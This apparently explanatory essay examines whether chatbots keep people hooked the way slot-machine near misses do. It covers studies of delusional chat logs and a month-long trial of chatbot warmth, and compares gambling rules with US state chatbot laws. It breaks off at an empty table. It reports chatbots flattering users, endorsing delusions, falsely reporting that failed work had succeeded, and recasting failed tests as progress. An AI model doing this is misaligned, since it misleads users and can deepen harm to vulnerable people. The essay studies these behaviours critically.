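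It is also unclear why ChatGPT kept the story going. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read parts of the transcript, suggested that chatbots may have picked up thriller plots from their training data, or that OpenAI's efforts to increase engagement had produced the cliffhangers. An OpenAI safety researcher replied that the company wanted people to return regularly, not to stay for hours, although Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day.

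A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode in Brooks and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic. Mania can make people sleep little and pursue grand ideas, so if Brooks was manic, that could partly explain both his long hours and the grand claims that ChatGPT endorsed. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his delusion.

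### Labelling 391,562 messages

Moore later led a study of many more conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, provided by 19 people or their families. Many came through a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

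The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. Six codes covered flattery and agreement by the chatbot, four covered romance or friendship, eight covered delusions and claims that the chatbot was conscious, eight covered suicide and violence, and two covered the user's loneliness and mental health. A message could have several codes.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the messages. For each code, it read a message and the three before it and gave a score from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the most sensitive ones needed a 9.

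To check the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people rating each message. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often the model and the humans each said yes, chance alone would produce 48.9% agreement:

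kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The published figure for agreement between the model and the human majority is .566, close to the .613 among the human raters on a similar measure. But the model flagged too many messages. It flagged 299 of the 560, and the human majority rejected 116 of those, while it missed only eight that the majority accepted.

Reliability also varied greatly between codes.

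| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Agreement between model and humans | Agreement among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | .50 | .54 |
| Claimed grand significance | 37.5% | .24 | .17 |
| Claimed or implied consciousness | 21% | .89 | .79 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | .90 | .60 |

The shares are averages across participants, and the agreement figures are kappas, which are rough because there were only 20 messages for each code. Still, the raters recognised romance fairly well but often disagreed about whether a chatbot had claimed grand significance, meaning that the user or an idea has historic or cosmic importance. This code best fits Brooks's supposedly revolutionary mathematics. The model flagged such a claim in 13 of the 20 test messages, and the human majority agreed on only four.

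### What came before long conversations

Moore and colleagues then tested which kinds of message came before the longest remaining conversations. For each code, they fitted this regression to individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The exponential of β₁ estimates how many times longer the rest of the conversation is when the message has the code, so a β₁ of 0.7 means about twice as long. After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after messages that did not. Claims of grand significance and claims by the chatbot to be conscious were also among the seven codes with the largest estimates. For the chatbot's claims to be conscious, the increase was apparently more than 50%.

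These estimates look like evidence that certain messages keep people talking, but the control for the fraction completed creates a problem. The number of messages remaining depends on that fraction and the conversation's total length:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

When the regression compares messages at the same fraction of the way through their conversations, any difference in the number of messages remaining is a difference in total length. For example, at the halfway point, 10 messages remain in a 20-message conversation and 100 remain in a 200-message one. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations, but not that conversations became longer after them.

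Romance could appear mostly in long conversations because it takes time to develop. If it had no effect on length but never appeared before the 50th message, every romantic message would belong to a conversation of at least 50 messages, while about half the conversations in these logs had no more than 14. The regression would still give romance a large positive estimate.

For a better comparison, researchers could take all the conversations that reached a set length, such as 50 messages, separate those with a romantic message at that point from those without, and count how many more messages each group exchanged. This would remove the advantage that long conversations have in the published regression.

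### Which came first

Even that comparison would not rule out reverse causation, in which heavy use leads to the chatbot's messages. A user who is already absorbed may say loving or grandiose things, and the chatbot may simply respond in kind. This is plausible given the logs, in which the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages after a user had done so. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such messages might cause heavy use or result from it, but they go further in their conclusion, writing that relationship themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

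Differences between people could also produce the association. Three of the 19 participants supplied 57% of the messages, and the regression compared conversations from different people as well as conversations from the same person. If one of the heaviest users often talked about romance, romantic messages would appear in long conversations even if they didn't lengthen any of them. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because messages from the same person are related, but this doesn't remove the differences between people.

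The study also has no comparison group. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Grand claims might be just as common in long conversations that did no harm.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, modelled how a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot changed the odds of another, and how quickly that influence faded. A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs much better than one in which they did not. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but after about two turns the chatbot influenced the user more than the user influenced the chatbot. Over whole conversations, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. This fits the newspaper's test, in which other chatbots continued the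 story they were given.

The order of messages is better evidence of influence than finding two kinds of message in the same conversation. But a shared topic, such as a new theory of physics, could still make both sides' messages delusional without either persuading the other. The labelling method might also exaggerate the influence, because the language model was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. A delusional message from the chatbot could therefore have made the user's next message look more delusional. Mehta and colleagues also modelled what people said, not how long they stayed, and someone could end a chat early and still believe what the chatbot said.

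### Finding "almost there" in the logs

None of the 28 codes covers only claims of progress. The code for praise and encouragement includes "You're on the right track", but it also covers compliments and emotional reassurance, and it applied to nearly two-thirds of the chatbots' messages.

The closest example comes from the code for explaining away evidence. After a test failed to produce a result, a chatbot told the user that this did not mean the idea was wrong and that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". The chatbot treated the failure as a step towards success, much as a gambler might treat a near miss on a slot machine. But the code covers any dismissal of evidence, and none of its 20 test messages was a clear example, so the check provides little evidence of whether the model can recognise one.

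A more useful coding scheme would mark each failed attempt and record whether the chatbot said success was close, said the attempt had succeeded, or plainly admitted failure. What the chatbot said about Brooks's encryption programs would count as a false report of success, and the "Phase 1" message as a progress claim. Researchers should also record whether each of the chatbot's claims was true.

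Researchers could compare what the same person did after similar failures. If people made more attempts after the chatbot said "almost there" than after it plainly admitted the failure, that would come much closer to showing a near-miss effect. Brooks's reality checks can't provide this comparison because ChatGPT reassured him every time. Larger collections of logs might, since a chatbot can reply differently to similar failures. But the replies also depend on the user's mood and the earlier conversation, so only an experiment that assigned replies at random could fully separate their effect from the user's existing enthusiasm.

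A second comparison group should include people who worked with a chatbot for weeks on a project that succeeded, such as a difficult program. If they heard "almost there" as often as people with impossible theories, the phrase alone would be a poor warning sign. It would be more useful to know whether their chatbots also told them when an attempt had failed.

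## A month-long trial of wanting and liking a chatbot

In 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute ran an experiment on how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They paid about 2,000 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned how friendly each person's chatbot was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the friendlier chatbots lost some of their appeal over the month, while people became sadder about the conversations ending.

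The trial provides direct evidence about how people's feelings towards a chatbot change, but only indirect evidence about near misses, because the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and gave people nothing to succeed or fail at.

### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually occur together, but addiction can separate them. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain this with their theory of incentive sensitisation, which holds that repeated drug use makes the brain's motivation system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything that signals it. The craving grows even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before, and sometimes less. A near miss can produce a brief, mild version of this separation when it displeases a gambler but makes the next spin more tempting.

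Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot that tries to befriend its users could produce this split between wanting and liking over several weeks. Such a chatbot might please people at first and leave them wanting more after the pleasure had faded.

### Setting the chatbot's warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to change how the model behaves. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

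new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, with features such as jokes, claims to have feelings or expressions of personal interest in the user. The other was distant. They then trained the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

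The researchers varied Llama's friendliness with a number, λ, which they set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, people talked to ordinary Llama. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama with λ at 0.28.

The researchers steered the chatbot instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can override instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for steered models.

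However, the vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. On separate tests, it raised the model's rate of sycophantic answers from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm chatbots probably also agreed with people more, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be effects of agreement.

### A month of ratings

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and then no contact with the chatbot for a month.

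The trial mainly compared the two warm settings (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). Participants gave every rating on a 100-point scale.

| What people rated | Warm chatbots compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm chatbots' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Lead stayed about the same |
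| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |

The fall from 11 points to 4 sounds as though people grew tired of the warm chatbots, but that was less than half of it. Warm chatbots lost 0.17 points per session and cold ones gained 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first:

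19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

The warm chatbots therefore lost only about 3 points out of 100, and the rest of the change came from people growing to like the cold ones more. First impressions exaggerated how much people would later prefer the warm chatbots, which matters for training that relies on short-term ratings.

As the measure of wanting, people rated one statement each Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by nearly 2 points a week on average, mostly in the final week. But the conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three weeks and ended for good after the fourth. People may have become sadder because they were about to lose the chatbot, even if they wanted it no more than they did at the start.

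This doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with warm chatbots, since everyone's access ended at the same time. But the difference was small, roughly 3 points over the month, and only just statistically significant (p = .045).

Sadness is also an odd measure of wanting. The results may better fit the older opponent-process theory, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit published in 1974 and Kirk and colleagues also cite. It holds that repeating a pleasant experience dulls the pleasure and strengthens the unpleasant feeling that follows when the experience stops. Incentive sensitisation predicts craving, which the researchers came closest to measuring when they asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems between sessions. They combined this question with one about using the chatbot's advice, and the warm chatbots scored only 2.7 points higher on the two together.

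Excitement can fade as attachment grows in a healthy relationship, such as a long marriage. Kirk and colleagues argue that the pattern in the trial was different because people also felt less understood as the weeks went by. But over the whole month, people with warm chatbots still felt more understood than people with cold ones.

### Individual changes

The researchers also sorted people by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. The 23% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more showed what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation.

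Warm chatbots produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones, so warmth can account for only a small part of the pattern. The gap was wider, at roughly 27% versus 18%, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one.

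"Dependency" is a strong word for this group, because the main analysis counted any fall in liking and any rise in sadness, however slight, and the final Friday probably made many people sadder.

### What people did at the end

The trial ended with a choice, because ratings can't measure what people would do for more time with a chatbot. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. They had reported more sadness than those who left (66 points versus 36).

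People said goodbye most often to moderately warm chatbots. They also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest one, and overall the difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues say that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If the 44% refers to the month-long group, about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye, which makes the month-long group about 1.6 times as likely to do so. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them may have contributed.

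People who had used warm chatbots also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. Discussing emotional topics raised this intention by 7.5 points. A single session had no clear effect a month later. The earlier experiments on gambling urges show that an intention may not lead to action.

The trial shows little about persistence because the sessions were scheduled. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and could miss only one session a week. If warm chatbots had made people much keener to return, fewer of their users might have dropped out. Dropout did not differ between the settings, but this is a weak test because participants were paid to continue. The researchers also had participants discuss each week whether they were willing to continue with the study, and plan to publish those results separately.

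### Mood and wellbeing

People felt slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage faded over the month. By the end, the two groups scored about the same on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average difference was probably tiny. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social connection either.

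This null result comes from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. According to the abstract, four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health", but people who debated policy ended the month in slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, while people who discussed their feelings did not. The published estimate of the policy group's gain is 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate is so close to the lower end of that range that one of the numbers is probably wrong.

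An earlier four-week trial gave people more freedom over how much they used a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation, some by text and some by voice. The kind of conversation made no significant difference to loneliness, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may already have been struggling, as may ChatGPT's heaviest users. A fixed timetable avoids this problem by giving everyone a similar amount of contact, but researchers then can't see who would have kept using the chatbot by choice.

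### Whether heavy use is addiction

Kirk and colleagues stop short of calling their result addiction. They point out that a larger dose of an addictive drug usually strengthens dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They think chatbot use is more likely to crowd out healthier activities.

Other researchers do use the word "addiction". Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They could place 224 of these entries in one of three types. "AI Genie" refers to the feeling that a chatbot will grant any wish with almost no effort from the user.

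| Type | Entries | Most common attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Interacting with admired characters or celebrities |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | An intimate relationship with the chatbot |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Looking for information |

Symptoms appeared in 197 entries. In 55% of these, the chatbot had come to dominate the person's thoughts or behaviour. In 32% it interfered with other parts of life, and in 23% the person had tried to cut down and failed. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still couldn't stop.

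These symptoms match parts of a widely used model of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Tolerance, another part of the model, did not appear in its usual form. People rarely needed more and more time to get the same effect, but many opened more chats or found more uses for the chatbot.

Shen and colleagues say their findings support the existence of chatbot addiction as a distinct phenomenon. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, suggests that the genie-like quality is "fuelling AI addiction". But the researchers searched Reddit for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and kept only entries by people who said they had the problem. The entries are good evidence that some people struggle to stop using chatbots, but they can't show how common this is or whether a clinician would diagnose a disorder.

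In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The reviewers do not consider relying on a chatbot for comfort a disorder in itself, but they consider use problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm.

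The records of the review's original literature search were lost, so the team had to check and rebuild its list of studies, which it does not present as complete. The review also covers work only up to 2025, so it does not include the Reddit study.

Dolan explains that someone attached to a person wants to stay close, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues mainly measured the last of these. They also asked about wanting to discuss problems between sessions, which is close to turning to someone when distressed, but they report no evidence that a chatbot gave people the security to explore.

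Much of the other research consists of surveys. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that almost all used questionnaires, usually given only once. More than half were of college or university students. Researchers also disagreed about basic terms. One 2025 paper classed dependence on AI as a form of behavioural addiction, while another that year described dependence as generally less severe than addiction.

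Questionnaires can make heavy chatbot use look like addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, note that at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction take their criteria from substance use disorders. A student who uses ChatGPT for every assignment and would miss it might score highly without being harmed. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that an addiction label needs convincing evidence of lost control, distress, negative consequences and impaired daily life.

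The Reddit entries describe all of these, but they are self-reports. Psychiatrists have seen some severe cases, and partly because of them, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating heavy chatbot use within a framework of behavioural addiction. Severe cases show that some people need help, but they don't establish that chatbots cause a separate disorder rather than give loneliness, mania or compulsive daydreaming a new outlet. In the Reddit study, 22 of the roleplay entries mentioned daydreaming that already disrupted the person's life.

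After the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users expressed grief, anger and distress on Reddit. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also grieve when a relationship ends, and that is not usually called withdrawal from an addiction. It would help to know how long users kept trying to restart the roleplay after it stopped working, as in the extinction phase of a gambling experiment, but the Reddit reactions don't measure that.

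### Whether uneven replies act as unpredictable rewards

Karen Shen, who led the Reddit study, had earlier proposed a more direct link with slot machines. In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), Shen and Dongwook Yoon identified four features that might encourage addiction: replies that vary, replies that appear immediately, notifications, and an empathetic, agreeable manner. They compared varying replies to the uncertain rewards of a slot machine, which they said tend to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. They also suggested that text appearing word by word signals that a reward is coming, as a slot machine's graphics do.

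This is an argument by analogy, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes it as an argument about design. It also confuses variation in wording with variation in reward. A chatbot can word each answer differently and still satisfy the user every time. In Skinner's terms, that user is rewarded for every response rather than on a variable-ratio schedule. The comparison with a slot machine holds only if some replies disappoint the user.

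The Reddit entries give this idea little support. The researchers used Shen and Yoon's list to guide their search for features that users blamed, and they found complaints about agreeable and instant replies. But none of their nine themes was about unpredictable replies. Among the 93 entries that had both a type and at least one blamed feature, 32 mentioned being able to customise the chatbot and 27 mentioned its limitless nature. One person said that the variety of new responses made AI search more addictive than ordinary browsing, though variety is not the same as an occasional win among many losses.

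A chatbot that grants every wish like a genie is unlike a slot machine, which pays out only some of the time. If these users were right about what attracted them, they kept coming back because the chatbot was reliable. Chai's experiment also suggests that reliability brings users back, since more of them returned when the company reduced the number of replies they wanted to regenerate.

People can be wrong about why they do things, however, and few gamblers would say they play because of a schedule of reinforcement. Of the 19 roleplay users who had tried hobbies or alternatives such as drawing and writing their own stories, 18 found them helpful for stopping. This suggests that they missed the stories more than the uncertainty of the next reply, but the sample is small, and writing a story also has unpredictable rewards.

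The slot machine comparison would best fit people whose requests usually fail, but the study also includes few of them. Most of the entries are about characters and companions, where almost any reply can continue the story. A programmer stuck on a bug may not think of the habit as an addiction or post about it on Reddit.

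## Rules on slot-machine near misses and on chatbot rewards

Gambling regulators have had to make rules about near misses without knowing whether near misses prolong play. In the late 1980s, Nevada banned one way of producing them and allowed another. US states are now making rules about how chatbots may reward children, and some legislators have used Skinner's terms in doing so. The gambling rules apply to chatbots only by analogy. The chatbot laws reflect legislators' concerns, but they aren't evidence that chatbots produce a near-miss effect.

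### How virtual reels produce near misses

On an old mechanical slot machine, a reel is about equally likely to land on any of its stops. If each of three reels has 22 stops and one jackpot symbol, the jackpot comes up once in 22³ = 10,648 spins on average. This limits the prize, because a casino that paid more than 10,648 times the stake would lose money. In 1984, Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit. A computer picks a random number for each reel from a longer list, called a virtual reel, and a table matches each number to one of the stops the player can see. Several numbers can match the same stop, so the designer can make some stops more likely than others.

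The longer list allows rarer jackpots, but it produces extra near misses only if the designer assigns many of its numbers to the blanks on either side of the jackpot symbol. In an invented example, a list of 64 numbers could have two for the jackpot symbol and six for each of the neighbouring blanks. Real machines work in the same way.

| What stops on the winning line | Visible stops | Numbers on the list | Chance if all stops were equally likely | Actual chance |
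|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol | 1 | 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Blank next to the jackpot symbol | 2 | 12 | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Anything else | 19 | 50 | 86.4% | 78.1% |

The player can usually also see the rows just above and below the winning line. When one of the neighbouring blanks stops on the line, the jackpot symbol is therefore in view, one place away. With three such reels:

P(jackpot) = (2/64)³ = 1 in 32,768

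P(three jackpot symbols in view, but not all on the line) = (14/64)³ − (2/64)³ ≈ 1 in 96

If all 22 stops were equally likely, these chances would be 1 in 10,648 and about 1 in 410. The table makes the jackpot a third as likely and the near miss four times as likely, and a player can't tell by looking at the reels. Barton and colleagues cite Harrigan and Dixon's study of manufacturers' design documents, which found that machines can show near misses much more often than would happen by chance.

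### What Nevada banned

Universal, a Japanese manufacturer, used software that first determined at random whether the player had won. If the player had lost, the software then chose which losing combination to display, and it favoured near misses on the winning line, such as seven, seven, bar. This second step didn't change the odds, because the spin was already lost.

The Nevada Gaming Commission ruled against this feature, and Universal had to change its machines. The state's rules for gaming devices now require a machine to display its outcome accurately. After selecting the outcome, the machine may not make a further variable decision that affects what the player sees.

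Nevada continued to allow virtual reels, in which a random number determines where each reel stops and the player sees that stop. The designer sets the weighting in advance, so the machine makes no second decision. A machine with the 64-number list above would pass this test, even though its jackpot symbols just miss far more often than the visible reels suggest.

The same goes for Strickland and Grote's 1967 machine, which produced frequent near misses on the winning line only through the arrangement of colours on its reels. Nevada's rule therefore restricts how a machine produces near misses but not how many a player sees. Its advantage is that an inspector can apply it by reading the software, without showing that near misses prolong gambling or finding out what the designer wanted.

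The Australian state of Queensland banned the intentional design of near misses. Barton and colleagues considered the ban justified, mainly because near misses arouse, motivate and frustrate players. Their evidence on whether near misses also keep people playing was evenly split.

A machine can also mislead players while displaying the outcome accurately. In an example from Barton and colleagues, a player bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 30 back. The machine plays winning sounds and animations, although the player has lost 45 credits. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. In the studies reviewed, players who saw more of these generally overestimated how much they were winning. A chatbot does something similar when it celebrates a fix that removes one error and introduces three.

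Since 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission has banned celebratory effects in online slots when the payout is no larger than the stake. Like Nevada's rule, this is easy to check because an inspector only has to compare two numbers.

### The clause California dropped

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, nearly included a rule on unpredictable rewards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July hearing, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, called this a "variable reinforcement schedule". Rewarding users after an inconsistent number of actions is Skinner's variable-ratio schedule, while rewarding them at unpredictable intervals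 resembles his variable-interval schedule, which rewards the first response after an unpredictable wait.

The committee was worried about chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" when a user goes quiet. This example fits neither schedule well, because the message prompts the user to come back rather than rewarding a response.

The clause was also very broad. It contained no test of purpose, so it could arguably have covered a chatbot whose answers were sometimes good and sometimes bad. It would also have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more "engagement, usage, or response rates", and a tutoring chatbot's suggestion to try one more exercise might have counted as such encouragement.

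Legislators removed the clause before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. The committee's analysis quotes a coalition of trade groups that objected to the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, its audits and its provision for private lawsuits. The coalition did not single out the rewards clause, so these objections don't explain why legislators removed it. The final law, SB 243, relies mainly on disclosures and on procedures for users who mention suicide. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of the three West Coast laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, concludes that SB 243 does not address engagement optimisation.

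### Oregon's rule on rewards and affirmations

A similar clause did become law in Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent an AI companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the user spends with it.

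Oregon's clause covers rewards delivered "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so the schedule is legally irrelevant. A companion that praises every message can break the rule as easily as one that praises at random. This is sensible because there is little evidence that unpredictability is what keeps people using chatbots. The word "affirmations" extends the rule beyond points and prizes to things the chatbot writes, while "system" suggests that one encouraging remark would not be enough to break it.

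The first of the purpose test's two alternatives is broad. It covers a companion that congratulates a child for finishing some homework, because the clause has no exception for reinforcing behaviour that is good for the child. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, distinguishes an educational companion that celebrates an A on a test from a companion that becomes sad or distant because the user didn't log in that day. A law would ideally make the same distinction.

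Whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends on how it is designed. It must be meant to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, whether platonic, intimate or romantic, and must do so in three ways:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the chat and encourage further use
- asking unprompted questions about emotional topics
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

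The three are joined by "and", so a chatbot that does only two of them is not a companion. Many general assistants remember past conversations and will discuss a user's personal life for as long as the user likes. Unprompted emotional questions are harder to judge. If a teenager asks for help with an essay and the assistant asks whether school has been stressful lately, that might qualify, but someone would still have to argue that the company designed the assistant to simulate a relationship.

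Oregon also exempts software that operates "solely" for purposes such as education, productivity or technical assistance. A dedicated coding assistant should therefore be exempt. It is harder to argue that an assistant that writes code, plans holidays and discusses break-ups serves only these purposes, but even without the exemption, it would count as a companion only if it met the definition.

Someone who suffers a loss or other injury because of a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The court can also order the operator to stop the violation and pay the plaintiff's legal fees. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a chatbot told a child "you're almost there" 20 times in an evening, a lawyer might ask for $20,000. But the operator's duty is to take reasonable measures, so a court might treat the failure to take them as one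 violation, worth $1,000.

The user would also have to show that the violation caused the injury. Suppose a teenager lost sleep after using a chatbot late into the night. The operator could reply that the teenager would have stayed up anyway, and no published experiment on progress claims could settle the argument. The user would still have to prove that there was an injury, although the fixed sum removes the need to prove how much it cost.

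### Washington's list of techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on the same day as Oregon's law but has no clause on variable rewards. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The duty applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors.

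The law's eight examples include excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", any statement designed to discourage breaks, and simulated distress when a user tries to leave. Experiments have shown that simulated distress can extend a chat.

Washington defines companion chatbots more broadly than Oregon does. A chatbot qualifies if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, even if nobody designed it for companionship. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this could include tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots. Technical assistance bots are exempt, but a bot can lose the exemption if it sustains a relationship and writes things likely to stir the user's emotions.

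Washington enforces its chatbot law through its Consumer Protection Act. Both the state's attorney general and private individuals can sue, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's comparison, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Individuals can claim their actual losses and legal fees, but the chatbot law provides no minimum sum like Oregon's $1,000. A child who has lost only time may therefore have little to gain from suing.

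Before the bill passed, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticised the bill's terms as too vague and argued for testable requirements based on concrete product features. Nevada's ban on a second decision comes much closer to that standard than a ban on "excessive" praise. But a slot machine has a small number of outcomes, whereas a chatbot can encourage someone in endless ways, and a more exact list of banned techniques would be easier to evade.

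The Future of Privacy Forum expects that opponents may argue that chatbot laws violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or conflict with federal law. Restrictions on praise seem more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than Nevada's rule was, because they limit what a chatbot may write.

### Later laws

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states by late August 2026. One of them, the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), includes much of what California dropped. From July 2027, it will forbid operators to give minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing engagement. According to ITIF, Colorado has a similar ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a federal bill from June, uses almost the same wording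 as Idaho's law.

Idaho's law covers publicly available software that primarily simulates human conversation, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. But its rewards clause is narrow. The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* says the clause targets "gamification", which suggests badges and daily streaks rather than encouraging words.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed another California chatbot law, SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with a longer set. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using praise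 or flattery "disproportionate to the context" or discouraging a child from taking breaks. Both rules apply regardless of the operator's purpose.

By default, SB 1119 also limits a child's time with an operator's companion chatbots to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The limits work whatever is keeping the child there, whether false encouragement, curiosity or a good story, but they also cut off a student who really is one correction away from a working program.

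### Whether "you're almost there" would count

Suppose a 15-year-old is trying to fix a program with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and the assistant writes "you're almost there" after each failure. How these laws apply depends on the type of chatbot and the type of reward.

| Law | Does it cover a general assistant? | Could "you're almost there" break it? | Is purpose part of the test? |
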